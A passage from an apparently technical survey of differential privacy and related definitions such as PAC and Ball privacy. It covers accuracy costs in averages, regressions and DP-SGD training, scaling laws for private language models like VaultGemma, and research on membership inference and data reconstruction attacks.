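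PAC privacy also depends on what the attacker doesn't know. Xiao and Devadas show that for averages of Gaussian data, the holder can sometimes meet the information limit for each individual without adding noise. With 101 people, one attribute and a limit of 0.01, the holder can release the exact average. But an attacker who knows 100 of the values can calculate the last one exactly from that average. To account for such an attacker, the holder has to recalculate the limit with that knowledge included.

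Repeated questions are difficult for a similar reason. The holder sets the noise by how much an answer varies across all the possible samples. An attacker who has already narrowed these down to a few can choose a question whose answer differs among those few but is the same for nearly all the others. The answer then gets little noise, although it reveals a lot to this attacker. Zhu and colleagues solve this by having the holder track what an ideal attacker would have learned so far and set each answer's noise accordingly. They proved that the limits on the information each answer reveals then add up, even if the attacker chooses every question after seeing the earlier answers.

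In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the system could answer a million questions while limiting the success rate of membership inference to 51.08%, and its predictions were 87.79% accurate. Differential privacy gives the same limit at ε = 0.04 and δ = 10⁻⁵, but Zhu and colleagues describe its guarantee as stronger. Their own guarantee assumes that the attacker learns about the secret sample only through the answers. The holder picks this sample from a list of possible samples, short enough to train a model on each one. If the list had 1,000 samples, an attacker who knew the list and whether ten or fifteen particular people were in the secret sample could probably identify it and so learn who else was in it. Differential privacy would still protect each remaining person from that attacker.

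Developers have started building PAC privacy into database software. *SIMD-PAC-DB* (2026) uses one secret sample for all the figures in a query's answer. An earlier version drew a new sample for each figure, so its guarantee covered only one figure at a time.

### Ball differential privacy

Margaryan and Gupta's Ball differential privacy keeps the original inequality but applies it to fewer pairs of datasets. Two datasets count as neighbours only if they differ in one record and the two versions of that record are at most a chosen distance r apart. If r covers the whole range of possible records, this is ordinary differential privacy. With a smaller r, the data holder can add proportionally less noise.

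Suppose a data holder clips incomes to between 0 and 150 and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 37.5 to each. The standard deviation is a quarter of the range, so ε is 24.4 under ordinary differential privacy. With r = 10, the same masked file satisfies Ball differential privacy with ε of about 1. An attacker will struggle to tell an income of 60 from one of 70, but can easily tell 0 from 150. Readers therefore can't learn much from an ε of 1 unless the holder also states r.

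Margaryan and Gupta designed the definition for cases where everyone knows that a person took part but the holder wants to hide the details of that person's record. They tested it on simple classifiers trained on embeddings, at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. With r set to the median distance between records with the same label, accuracy on a set of bank customers' questions was 63.6%, compared with 27.1% under ordinary differential privacy. On news articles, accuracy was only slightly higher than under ordinary differential privacy, at 86.2% compared with 85.6%.

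They also simulated an attacker who knows every other record and has narrowed the target to ten candidates. At ε = 2, this attacker has in theory at most a 20.2% chance of picking the right one, compared with 10% for a random guess. On the news data, the attacker succeeded 15.3% of the time against Ball differential privacy and 13.8% against ordinary differential privacy, a difference within the margin of error. At ε = 8, the limit rises to 59.9%, and on a set of film reviews the attacker succeeded 40.8% of the time.

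The version in these tests doesn't protect labels, so it wouldn't hide a diagnosis if the model were learning to predict it. The choice of r can also leak information. Margaryan and Gupta based r on distances within each dataset, and they note that a data holder who estimates r from sensitive records has to protect that estimate too.

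## What the guarantee costs in estimates and regressions

Noise makes a published figure less accurate, but most survey figures are already inexact because the survey covers only part of the population. Suppose a city asks 1,000 randomly chosen residents their income. If incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, the average of the answers, without any added noise, typically misses the citywide average by 30,000/√1,000, or about $949. This is the sampling error, and the accuracy lost to noise is easiest to judge by comparing it with this error.

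To publish the average privately, the city first clips each income to between $0 and $100,000. Replacing one resident can then change the average by at most $100,000/1,000 = $100, which is the average's sensitivity. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 × $100, or $141. The noise is independent of the sampling error, so their squares add, and the total error rises from $949 to √(949² + 141²) = $959. A survey of 978 people published without noise would be just as accurate, so adding the noise has the same effect as losing 22 answers. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of $1,414, and the result is only as accurate as a noise-free survey of 310 people.

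In the local model, each resident adds noise before answering. The noise has to cover the full range of incomes, so at ε = 1 it has a standard deviation of $141,421. Averaging 1,000 answers reduces the standard deviation to $4,472, which makes the survey about as accurate as a survey of 43 people without noise.

| Source of error in the average | 1,000 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | $949 | $4,243 |
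| Noise, central model, ε = 1 | $141 | $2,828 |
| Noise, central model, ε = 0.1 | $1,414 | $28,284 |
| Noise, local model, ε = 1 | $4,472 | $20,000 |

In the central model, the noise reduces accuracy most for small groups. With 50 people instead of 1,000, the sampling error is 4.5 times as large, but the noise is 20 times as large. At ε = 0.1, the private average for 50 people is hardly more informative than the income of one randomly chosen resident. If a company publishes the average pay of all its 50 employees, there is no sampling error, so all of the error comes from the noise.

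*Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy* (Clark, Garfinkel and claffy) gives an example in which 100 firms each report what share of their computers have the latest security patch. At ε = 1, the published average is within 0.03 of the true average about 95% of the time, which is accurate enough to judge the industry. But if the data holder publishes how many firms fall into each of several bands, noise of one or two firms can erase a band of one, though it hardly matters for a band of 100.

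### Clipping and its bias

Clipping also distorts the average, as it did with Farid's income. Suppose five of the 1,000 residents earn $300,000. Counting each of them as 100,000 lowers the average by $1,000, and surveying more people wouldn't help, because a larger sample would contain about the same share of high earners. The city could raise the upper bound to 300,000, but that would triple the noise. The table shows how far the published figure typically falls from the exact average of the 1,000 incomes under each bound.

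| Upper bound | Bias | Total error at ε = 1 | Total error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | −$1,000 | $1,010 | $1,732 |
| $300,000 | 0 | $424 | $4,243 |

The higher bound is better at ε = 1 and much worse at ε = 0.1. Raising the bound by a dollar restores a dollar to the total for each person above it, but also increases the average size of the noise in the total by 1/ε dollars. Raising it is therefore worthwhile only while more than about 1/ε people are above it, which means one person at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 0.1. *Instance-optimal Mean Estimation Under Differential Privacy* (2021) derives a similar rule for records with d attributes and Gaussian noise. The best bound on a record's length leaves about √(2d/ρ) records above it, where ρ is the privacy parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, so the holder should clip more records when they have more attributes.

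The city can't take the bound directly from its records, but it can use part of the privacy budget to make a noisy estimate of a high percentile. Cai, Wang and Zhang (2019), in *The Cost of Privacy*, tried this with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of simulated Gaussian data. The errors were similar to those with a theoretically chosen bound, but they warn against expecting the same from skewed data or data with extreme values. Income data usually have extreme values, and *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) confirms the problem on datasets of that kind, where the best percentile varied so much that no fixed choice worked well in general.

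A cleverer method can't remove the conflict. Kamath, Mouzakis and colleagues (2023), in *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation*, considered every distribution with a variance of at most 1. They proved that if a private method's bias can be as large as β but no larger, and δ is small enough, its mean squared error in the worst case is at least proportional to

1/n + β² + 1/(n²ε²β²).

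The first term is the sampling error and the second is the bias. The third is the extra error from keeping the bias low, and it quadruples each time the holder halves β. Bias is especially troublesome when researchers combine many private estimates, for example from 100 hospitals, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias.

Symmetric distributions are an exception because clipping can remove equal amounts from both ends. Kamath and colleagues constructed an unbiased private estimate of the mean for these distributions. Their method requires δ > 0, and they proved that no unbiased private estimate of the mean exists when δ = 0, even for Gaussian data.

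### How the cost grows with the number of variables

Cai and colleagues asked how accurate any private method can be when the holder publishes d averages at once. They studied the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the distribution that is hardest for it. For small δ and large enough n and d, the total squared error over all d averages is at least proportional to

σ² × ( d/n + d² log(1/δ) / (n²ε²) ),

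where σ limits the spread of each attribute. The first term is the ordinary sampling error and the second is the cost of privacy. Doubling the number of people halves the first term and quarters the second. Doubling the number of attributes doubles the first and quadruples the second.

The d² arises because one person can affect all d averages. As with a release of many counts, the variance of the noise in each average must then grow in proportion to d, and summing over the d averages gives d². Clipping each attribute and adding Gaussian noise achieves this rate for bounded data and comes within a logarithmic factor of it for other data without heavy tails.

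Privacy adds more error than sampling does when the number of people, n, is below about d log(1/δ)/ε², where d is the number of attributes. With 200 attributes and δ = 10⁻⁷, that threshold is roughly 3,200 people at ε = 1 and 320,000 at ε = 0.1. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

For a linear regression with d inputs, Cai and colleagues proved a lower bound proportional to

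σ² × ( d/n + d² / (n²ε²) ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the inputs don't explain. They also gave an algorithm that matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. If only s of the inputs matter, the holder can avoid much of the cost of having many others. The privacy term of their algorithm for this case grows with (s log d)² instead of d², again leaving out some logarithmic factors.

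In the local model, the penalty doesn't fade as the data grow. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, studied records of limited length with ε at most 1. They found that estimating d averages from n people is about as hard as estimating them without privacy from only

nε²/d people.

With 100,000 people, 10 attributes and ε = 0.5, the effective sample size falls to 2,500. According to *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Statistical Minimax Rates* (2013), the same reduction occurs in many other estimation problems.

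The error is larger for data without a fixed range. If the holder knows only that the variance is at most 1, the best possible mean squared error in the local model is proportional to 1/√(nε²), compared with 1/n without privacy. For a million people and ε = 1, the typical error rises from about 0.001 to about 0.03, again ignoring constants.

The choice of noise also affects the error. When records are vectors with a fixed maximum length, adding Laplace noise to each of the d attributes gives an error that grows with d². A method from Duchi and colleagues reduces this to d by replacing each person's record with a random point on a large sphere, usually on the side the record points towards. On drug-use data, a related method that picks corners of a cube had about a fifth of the mean squared error of Laplace noise for the same guarantee.

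### Adding noise to a regression

An ordinary regression finds the coefficients that make the sum of squared prediction errors as small as possible. If X holds the inputs, with one row per person, and y lists the outcomes, the coefficients are

β̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

The data enter this formula only through the sufficient statistics XᵀX and Xᵀy, whose entries are sums over all the people. A data holder can clip the data, add noise to these sums and then solve for the coefficients as post-processing.

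Another approach adds noise to the objective, the function that the regression minimises. Written out, the sum of squared errors is

yᵀy − 2βᵀXᵀy + βᵀXᵀXβ.

The functional mechanism adds Laplace noise to the coefficients of this polynomial and finds the β that minimises the noisy version. For linear regression this is close to the first approach, because the coefficients are the same sums. The algorithm that Cai and colleagues analysed instead starts with all regression coefficients at zero and improves them in small noisy steps. Each step uses a different group of people, so each person's data affect only one step and the steps don't have to split the privacy budget.

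Suppose a data holder regresses income on years of education for 1,000 people. Both variables are scaled to run from −1 to 1 and average zero, and the fitted line passes through the origin. The sum of xy is 100 and the sum of x² is 200, so the slope is 100/200, or 0.5. If the part of income that education doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 0.3, the sampling error of the slope is 0.3/√200, or about 0.021.

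Replacing one person changes the sum of x² by at most 1 and the sum of xy by at most 2, so a sensitivity of 3 covers both. At ε = 1, the holder adds Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 to each sum. The noise moves the slope by about 0.024, and the total error is 0.032.

With 50 people, the sum of x² is only 10 and the noise is just as large. The noisy sum is below zero about 2% of the time, and it is often close enough to zero to make the slope implausibly large. Some methods prevent this by adding a constant to the sum, but the constant pulls the slope towards zero.

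### The same regression on a masked file

Now suppose the holder releases all 1,000 records after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, a quarter of the range, to both variables. The noise in income makes the slope less precise but doesn't bias it. The noise in education does. It spreads people out along the education axis without changing their incomes to match, so the fitted line becomes flatter. Statisticians call this attenuation, and it multiplies the slope by

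Var(x) / (Var(x) + σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Here that is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.25) = 0.44, so an analyst who runs an ordinary regression on the masked file gets a slope of about 0.22 instead of 0.5. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.28. With a million records, the interval would be far narrower and the answer would still be 0.22. In a regression with several inputs, part of the lost effect can shift to inputs correlated with education, whose coefficients then become wrong as well.

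An analyst who knows σ² can subtract 1,000 × 0.25 from the sum of squares of the masked education values and get a slope that is close to right on average. The typical error is then 0.070, a little over twice that of the private slope. But if the holder keeps σ² secret, as many agencies have done with their masking, the analyst can't make this correction and may not realise it is needed. Clark and colleagues consider disclosing the amount of noise critical, partly to prevent damaging conclusions that the data can't support.

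Analysts can run as many regressions as they like on the masked file. If the holder published three private regressions of this kind at a total ε of 1, each slope would be off by about 0.074, slightly more than the corrected slope from the masked file. But the masked file protects people far less, with an ε of about 39 at δ = 10⁻⁵ by the exact Gaussian condition. With a total ε of 39, the holder could publish 39 private regressions, each with an error of 0.032.

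Some ad hoc schemes avoid attenuation. For example, adding noise with the same correlations as the data leaves the slope at 0.5 on average. Attenuation still occurs under local differential privacy if people simply add noise to their own inputs. Duchi and colleagues recommend that each person instead receive the current coefficients, work out how their own record would change them, and send back a randomised version of that change.

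### Standard errors have to include the noise

A private regression can also mislead if its standard errors account only for sampling error. In the example with 1,000 people, an analyst who ignored the privacy noise would report a standard error of 0.021 when the true standard error is 0.032. A nominal 95% confidence interval would then contain the true slope only about 80% of the time.

In *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees*, Lin, Slavković and Bhoomireddy (2025) simulated regressions with 1,000 records and five inputs, at a privacy level of roughly ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Over 2,000 repetitions, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the privacy noise contained the true coefficient only 60% to 65% of the time. Intervals that accounted for the noise contained it 95% to 96% of the time, but they were more than twice as wide.

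Their method, BinAgg, divides people into bins with similar inputs, using a private procedure to draw the boundaries. It then adds noise to the number of people in each bin and to the sums of their inputs and outcomes, and runs a weighted regression on the bins. The noise in the inputs would flatten the slopes, as in the masked file, but BinAgg subtracts the noise's known effect.

In tests of *PrivATE* (2025), a method for estimating a treatment's average effect, confidence intervals that ignored the privacy noise also contained the true effect less often than stated. *High-Dimensional Differentially Private Quantile Regression* (2025) shows that accounting for the variance of the final privacy noise keeps an interval valid but also widens it, which makes real effects harder to detect.

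Confidence intervals computed with correct formulas can still be slightly off in practice. *Online differentially private inference in stochastic gradient descent* (2025) compares two kinds of interval for a regression with five inputs and 200,000 records. At the stronger of two privacy levels, one kind contained the true value slightly too often and the other not often enough. Both were closer to the target rate at the weaker level.

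*Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (2026) covers two common ways of comparing how often a disease occurs in two groups. The private intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, but they were visibly wider at small ε, and the estimates were slightly too high. Ratios often have this bias because underestimating the denominator raises the result more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

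### Results on real data

The best-known warning about the drawbacks of differential privacy comes from medicine. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether a hospital could privately train a regression that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details.

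They trained models on data from 2,644 patients and used another 853 patients for a simulated clinical trial. They trained 100 models at each of five ε values (0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100). The two private methods were the functional mechanism and an ordinary regression fitted to synthetic records generated from a private histogram.

Each simulated patient went through three versions of a 90-day warfarin treatment. The starting dose was the standard 10 milligrams a day in the first version, came from an ordinary regression in the second, and came from a differentially private regression in the third. Simulated doctors then adjusted the dose after regular blood tests. The simulation used a model of the body's response to warfarin to predict how quickly each patient's blood would clot, and published risk figures to convert clotting speed into chances of stroke, bleeding and death.

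At ε of 5 or less, dosing patients with differentially private models generally led to significantly more harm than giving everyone the same starting dose, with risks up to 1.26 times as high. The models showed a benefit only at ε of 20 or more, and even then the functional mechanism didn't significantly reduce bleeding.

Fredrikson and colleagues also attacked the models. Their attacker knew a patient's dose and background and used the model to infer a gene variant that affects the dose. With an ordinary regression, the attacker was correct up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common variant. With the functional mechanism at an ε of 1 or less, the attack was only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that no ε gave both useful doses and adequate privacy.

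The patient safety result is a serious warning, but we learn less about differential privacy from the attack. The attacker was only about 3 percentage points more accurate for patients in the training data than for other patients. Most of the attacker's success therefore came from the general link between genes and dose, which the differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover, as in Gertrude's case. A model noisy enough to hide that link is unlikely to choose good doses.

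Private regression has also improved since 2014. Lin and colleagues compared BinAgg with two other private methods: AdaSSP, which adds noise to the sufficient statistics, and DP-GD, which takes noisy gradient-descent steps. They used nine public datasets and the same privacy level as in their simulation. The table shows results for five of the datasets. The error is the sum of squared prediction errors divided by the sum of squared outcomes.

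| Records | Inputs | Ordinary regression | BinAgg | AdaSSP | DP-GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182 | 4 | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.690 | 0.677 |
| 345 | 6 | 0.084 | 0.151 | 0.229 | 0.102 |
| 4,177 | 10 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.059 |
| 6,497 | 12 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.203 | 0.120 |
| 21,263 | 81 | 0.131 | 0.203 | 0.429 | 0.420 |

BinAgg had the lowest or joint-lowest error of the private methods on seven of the nine datasets. Its error was still more than twice that of an ordinary regression on the dataset with 182 records, and about a third higher on the one with 4,177. The choice of method often mattered more than the size of the dataset. On the dataset with 6,497 records, AdaSSP had nine times the error of BinAgg under the same guarantee.

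These figures are somewhat optimistic because Lin and colleagues took the clipping bounds for BinAgg and AdaSSP from the data without protecting them, to keep the comparison controlled. A real data holder couldn't do this and might have to use looser bounds. In a separate simulation, loose bounds on the inputs hurt AdaSSP more than BinAgg, because BinAgg uses them only to draw its first bin and later discards bins that contain almost nobody.

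## What the guarantee costs in trained models

A data holder can set the noise for an average or a regression because it knows the most that one person's record could change the sums. There is usually no useful limit on how much one person's record could change the finished weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts). Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) therefore limits each person's influence and adds noise at every step of training.

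Ordinary training improves the weights in many small steps. At each step, the computer takes a batch of records and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD works like this:

1. Draw a random batch in which every record has the same small chance, q, of being included.
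2. Calculate a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the total. Here σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, B, and use the result to move the weights.
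6. Add the step's privacy loss to the running total, and stop before the total exceeds the budget.

Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, write steps 3 to 5 as

θ_new = θ − (η/B) × ( Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + σCξ ),

where θ is the list of weights, gᵢ is the gradient of record i, η sets the size of the step, and ξ is a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

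Adding or removing a record changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the record is. Each step is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with a known sensitivity, and the composition rule bounds the privacy loss of the whole run. A record affects only the steps whose batches include it, and the attacker doesn't know which steps those are, so each step uses much less of the privacy budget than it would if every batch included every record. Holders usually choose ε, δ and the number of steps first, then use software called a privacy accountant to find the noise multiplier.

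The ε that the accountant calculates depends on how the software draws the batches. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) reports that most practical systems shuffle the records and split them into batches, but their ε is calculated as if the batches were drawn independently. Shuffling can give a weaker guarantee, so the reported ε may be too low.

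Ertan and van Dijk also proved that longer training can't make the noise unnecessary. If one pass through shuffled data takes M steps and σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), a worst-case attacker who sees every noisy update can tell two neighbouring datasets apart much better than chance. For 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.23, and below it the attacker succeeds at least about 73% of the time. For a million steps, the threshold falls only to 0.19.

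Separate gradients also take a lot of memory, especially for long texts. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) reduces memory use by estimating the length of each gradient instead of calculating it exactly, and accounts for the estimate in the privacy proof. On a language model with a billion weights, the method was as accurate as standard private training.

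### Large batches, more data and public pre-training

Suppose a model has a million weights, C = 1 and σ = 1. The noise in the summed gradient then has a length of about √1,000,000, or 1,000. With a batch of 1,000 records, dividing by the batch size leaves noise of length 1, which is the maximum length of the average clipped gradient. With a batch of 100,000, the noise has a length of 0.01.

But if the number of records stays the same, a larger batch includes each person more often, so keeping the same ε requires a larger σ. With ten times as many people, the holder can use batches ten times as large without changing q, σ or ε. The noise in each step then falls to a tenth, but each step needs about ten times as much computation.

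Public pre-training reduces how much the model has to learn from noisy gradients. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with two copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One was already pre-trained and the other started from random weights. Both then trained on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the pre-trained copy learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, it learned only those that appeared 60 times per pass, and the other copy learned none. At ε = 13 or below, neither copy learned any.

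The guarantee covers only the data used in private training. If a model memorised someone's address during ordinary pre-training, private training afterwards doesn't remove it.

### Accuracy on images

Before 2025, much of the evidence came from small photographs, such as those in the CIFAR-10 dataset. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best private models had reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 1 and a little over 80% at ε ≈ 8 (the latter with δ = 10⁻⁵). Models without privacy exceeded 99%. These figures fit Domingo-Ferrer's warning that meaningful privacy can reduce accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

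The loss in accuracy can be much smaller when the task is easier and the privacy budget is looser. In 2026, Bourne and Allison trained a classifier on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, at ε = 16 and δ = n^(−1.1), where n is the number of training images. The classifier was 96.1% accurate, one percentage point below the same kind of model trained without differential privacy.

### Scaling laws for private language models

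Developers use scaling laws to predict a language model's quality from its size, training data and amount of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived such laws for private training. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, using 18 levels of noise. They used a privacy accountant to work out which combinations of ε, batch size and number of people would produce each level of noise. Their main results use δ = 10⁻⁸ and assume each person contributes one piece of text.

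The best private models were much smaller than ordinary ones. With data from 100 million people and 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. Ordinary training works well with about 20 tokens of text per parameter, but private training with ε between 1 and 10 usually worked best with 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeated uses of the same text.

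With the same 100 million people and ε = 1, computation beyond about 10²⁰ operations brought little further gain. Improving the model past that point requires more people or a larger ε, as well as more computation. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model efficiently might take data from a billion people, ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations.

The best configurations matched the accuracy of more conventional ones with between a fifth and a hundredth of the computation. Even with the privacy budget loosened to ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was closer to the one at ε = 1 than to the 20 usual in ordinary training.

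### VaultGemma

Google Research applied these laws in training VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. It was then the largest open model whose entire pre-training was differentially private. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training ran for 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 text sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The final loss was within 1% of the predicted value.

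The table compares its benchmark scores with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 doesn't isolate the effect of private training, because VaultGemma was trained on the older Gemma 2's data.

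In September 2026, Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example of private pre-training, and they also compared it with Gemma 2. They asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and measured what share of the claims matched Wikipedia. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, compared with 50.3% for a Gemma 2 model with twice as many parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those articles existed. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, well above GPT-2's 27.7%.

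Private fine-tuning also made a model produce more false claims. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On the AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct without privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 gave no measurable improvement. The private models spread their probabilities over more possible next words, which may explain some of the errors. They often produced made-up details in place of facts they had failed to learn.

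VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A person's data may span several sequences, and the sampling process could include the same document up to seven times. By the rule for groups, seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of 14, which allows their presence to make an output 1.2 million times as likely.

Sinha and colleagues tested about a million training samples and found no memorised text in VaultGemma, though all the ordinary Gemma models had memorised some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose sequences that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first half of each sequence, VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. This is consistent with the guarantee,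 which applies to each copy as a separate record.

### Who loses the most accuracy

Suppose 100 people in a batch of 10,000 belong to a small group. After clipping, their gradients can move the average by at most 0.01C, but the noise is the same as for a pattern that everyone shares. Clipping can also reduce their influence more than other people's, because records that the model handles badly often have long gradients.

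Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) that private training reduced accuracy most for underrepresented groups. Ramesh and colleagues found a similar problem for rare information in their experiment with invented facts, where models at a given ε learned less when facts were repeated fewer times.

These records can also be the ones that most need protection. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) finds that even models that generalise well can expose outliers, noisy records and records that are hard to classify. Collecting more data from a small group may help with both problems, because the group then has more influence and each member stands out less.

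### What a budget of 8 means

Data holders often choose ε around 8 to limit the loss of accuracy. If nothing else is known about the method, an ε of 8 allows an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of up to e⁸, or about 2,981, which could turn a 1% suspicion into a 97% one. An attacker who starts with even odds could be right more than 99.9% of the time.

The noise in a particular method may give much better protection than this. For a single release with Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best possible attacker who starts with even odds is right only about 80% of the time. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, calculate risk from the full range of false positives and false negatives that a method allows. This let them use about 20% less noise than older calculations required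 for the same level of risk, which raised accuracy on one text-classification task from 52% to 70%.

Practical attacks often perform even worse. In *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), four membership attacks came close to random guessing at ε of about 6 to 9. *DIME* (2026) tested five attacks on image generators trained on 1,000 CelebA photographs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacks identified between 10.2% and 22.4% of the training images when the generators were trained without differential privacy, but at most 1.8% at ε = 1, 4 or 10 with δ = 10⁻⁵. With so few photographs, however, the noise may also have prevented the generators from learning much, which would leave less information for the attacks to detect.

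Auditors get very different results when they plant a record designed to be easy to detect, such as a photograph with the wrong label. They train many models with the record and many without it, then measure how reliably they can tell the two groups apart. Modi and colleagues report that such audits have shown the true ε is within about 30% of the proved limit, in some cases using only the final model. The worst case can therefore happen, even if most people's records are much harder to detect.

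### What large budgets still rule out

Reconstructing a whole record takes much more information than detecting that it was in the data. Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026), in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, studied an attacker who knows every record except one. They measured the privacy budget by ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy. A ρ of about 1.05 implies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

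They proved that for any private method and any attack, the mean squared error is at least

(1/2πe) × exp( (2/d)(h − ρ) )

times the error of always guessing zero. Here d is the number of values in the record, and h is its entropy (the attacker's uncertainty beforehand) after scaling the values to an average square of 1. If the values are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, the bound simplifies to e^(−2ρ/d).

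At ρ = 1.05, an attacker trying to recover a single number could in principle reduce the error to 12% of the error from guessing. For 25 independent numbers, the minimum error is 92% of the error from guessing. For the 12,288 values in a small colour image, it would be 99.98% if the values were independent.

Values in real data usually depend on each other. The 25 electricity readings lie on one line, so their effective dimension is 1. The minimum therefore falls back to 12%. In general, accurate reconstruction is impossible when ρ is far below the effective dimension, so the same ε can protect a complex photograph well but a short or highly predictable record badly.

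Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also built an attack that works once ρ is well above that dimension. It targets a linear regression with noise added to the finished coefficients. Before the noise is added, the gradients of all the records and a known term that keeps the coefficients small sum to zero. The attacker adds up this term and the gradients of the known records, and the gradient needed to bring the total to zero points towards the missing record. In tests on photographs of elephants and pandas, the missing image became recognisable as ρ approached and passed the number of values in the image. For 12,288 values, that corresponds to ε of about 13,000 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

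The lower bound applies to neural networks too, but the successful attack is specific to linear regression. A very large privacy budget may therefore be safer for a neural network than the attack suggests, but nobody can rely on that without a proof.

Bourne and Allison's bounds, published in October 2026, are for DP-SGD itself. A data holder can calculate them before training from the sampling rate, the noise multiplier and a sample of similar data. The bounds apply to an attacker who sees every intermediate update and knows the population's distribution and every record except the target. On CelebA at ε = 16, where the classifier was 96.1% accurate, this attacker's typical pixel error was at least 51% of the error from guessing the average image. At ε = 8, this lower bound was between 68% and 75% on the four image datasets they tested.

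These are averages over the population, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's images more accurately. Even a poor reconstruction can reveal something sensitive, such as whether a person wears a headscarf. A large privacy budget protects a single value, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis, much less than it protects a photograph.

### Comparison with heuristic defences

Some developers try to protect training data without a formal guarantee, for example by stopping training early or changing the model's outputs. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) retested five such defences with stronger membership attacks and found about ten times as much leakage as earlier tests had. None of the five could compete with well-tuned DP-SGD, even when DP-SGD's ε was too large to guarantee anything useful. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues note that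 some of these ε values were well above 1,000.

The earlier tests gave too little weight to the most exposed people. Suppose an attack always gives the right answer for 10 people out of 10,000 and guesses at random for the rest. Its average accuracy is 50.05%, so the defence looks almost perfect even though those 10 people have no protection. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) makes the same criticism of newer tests that report how many members an attack finds at a low false-positive rate, because they still average over everyone.

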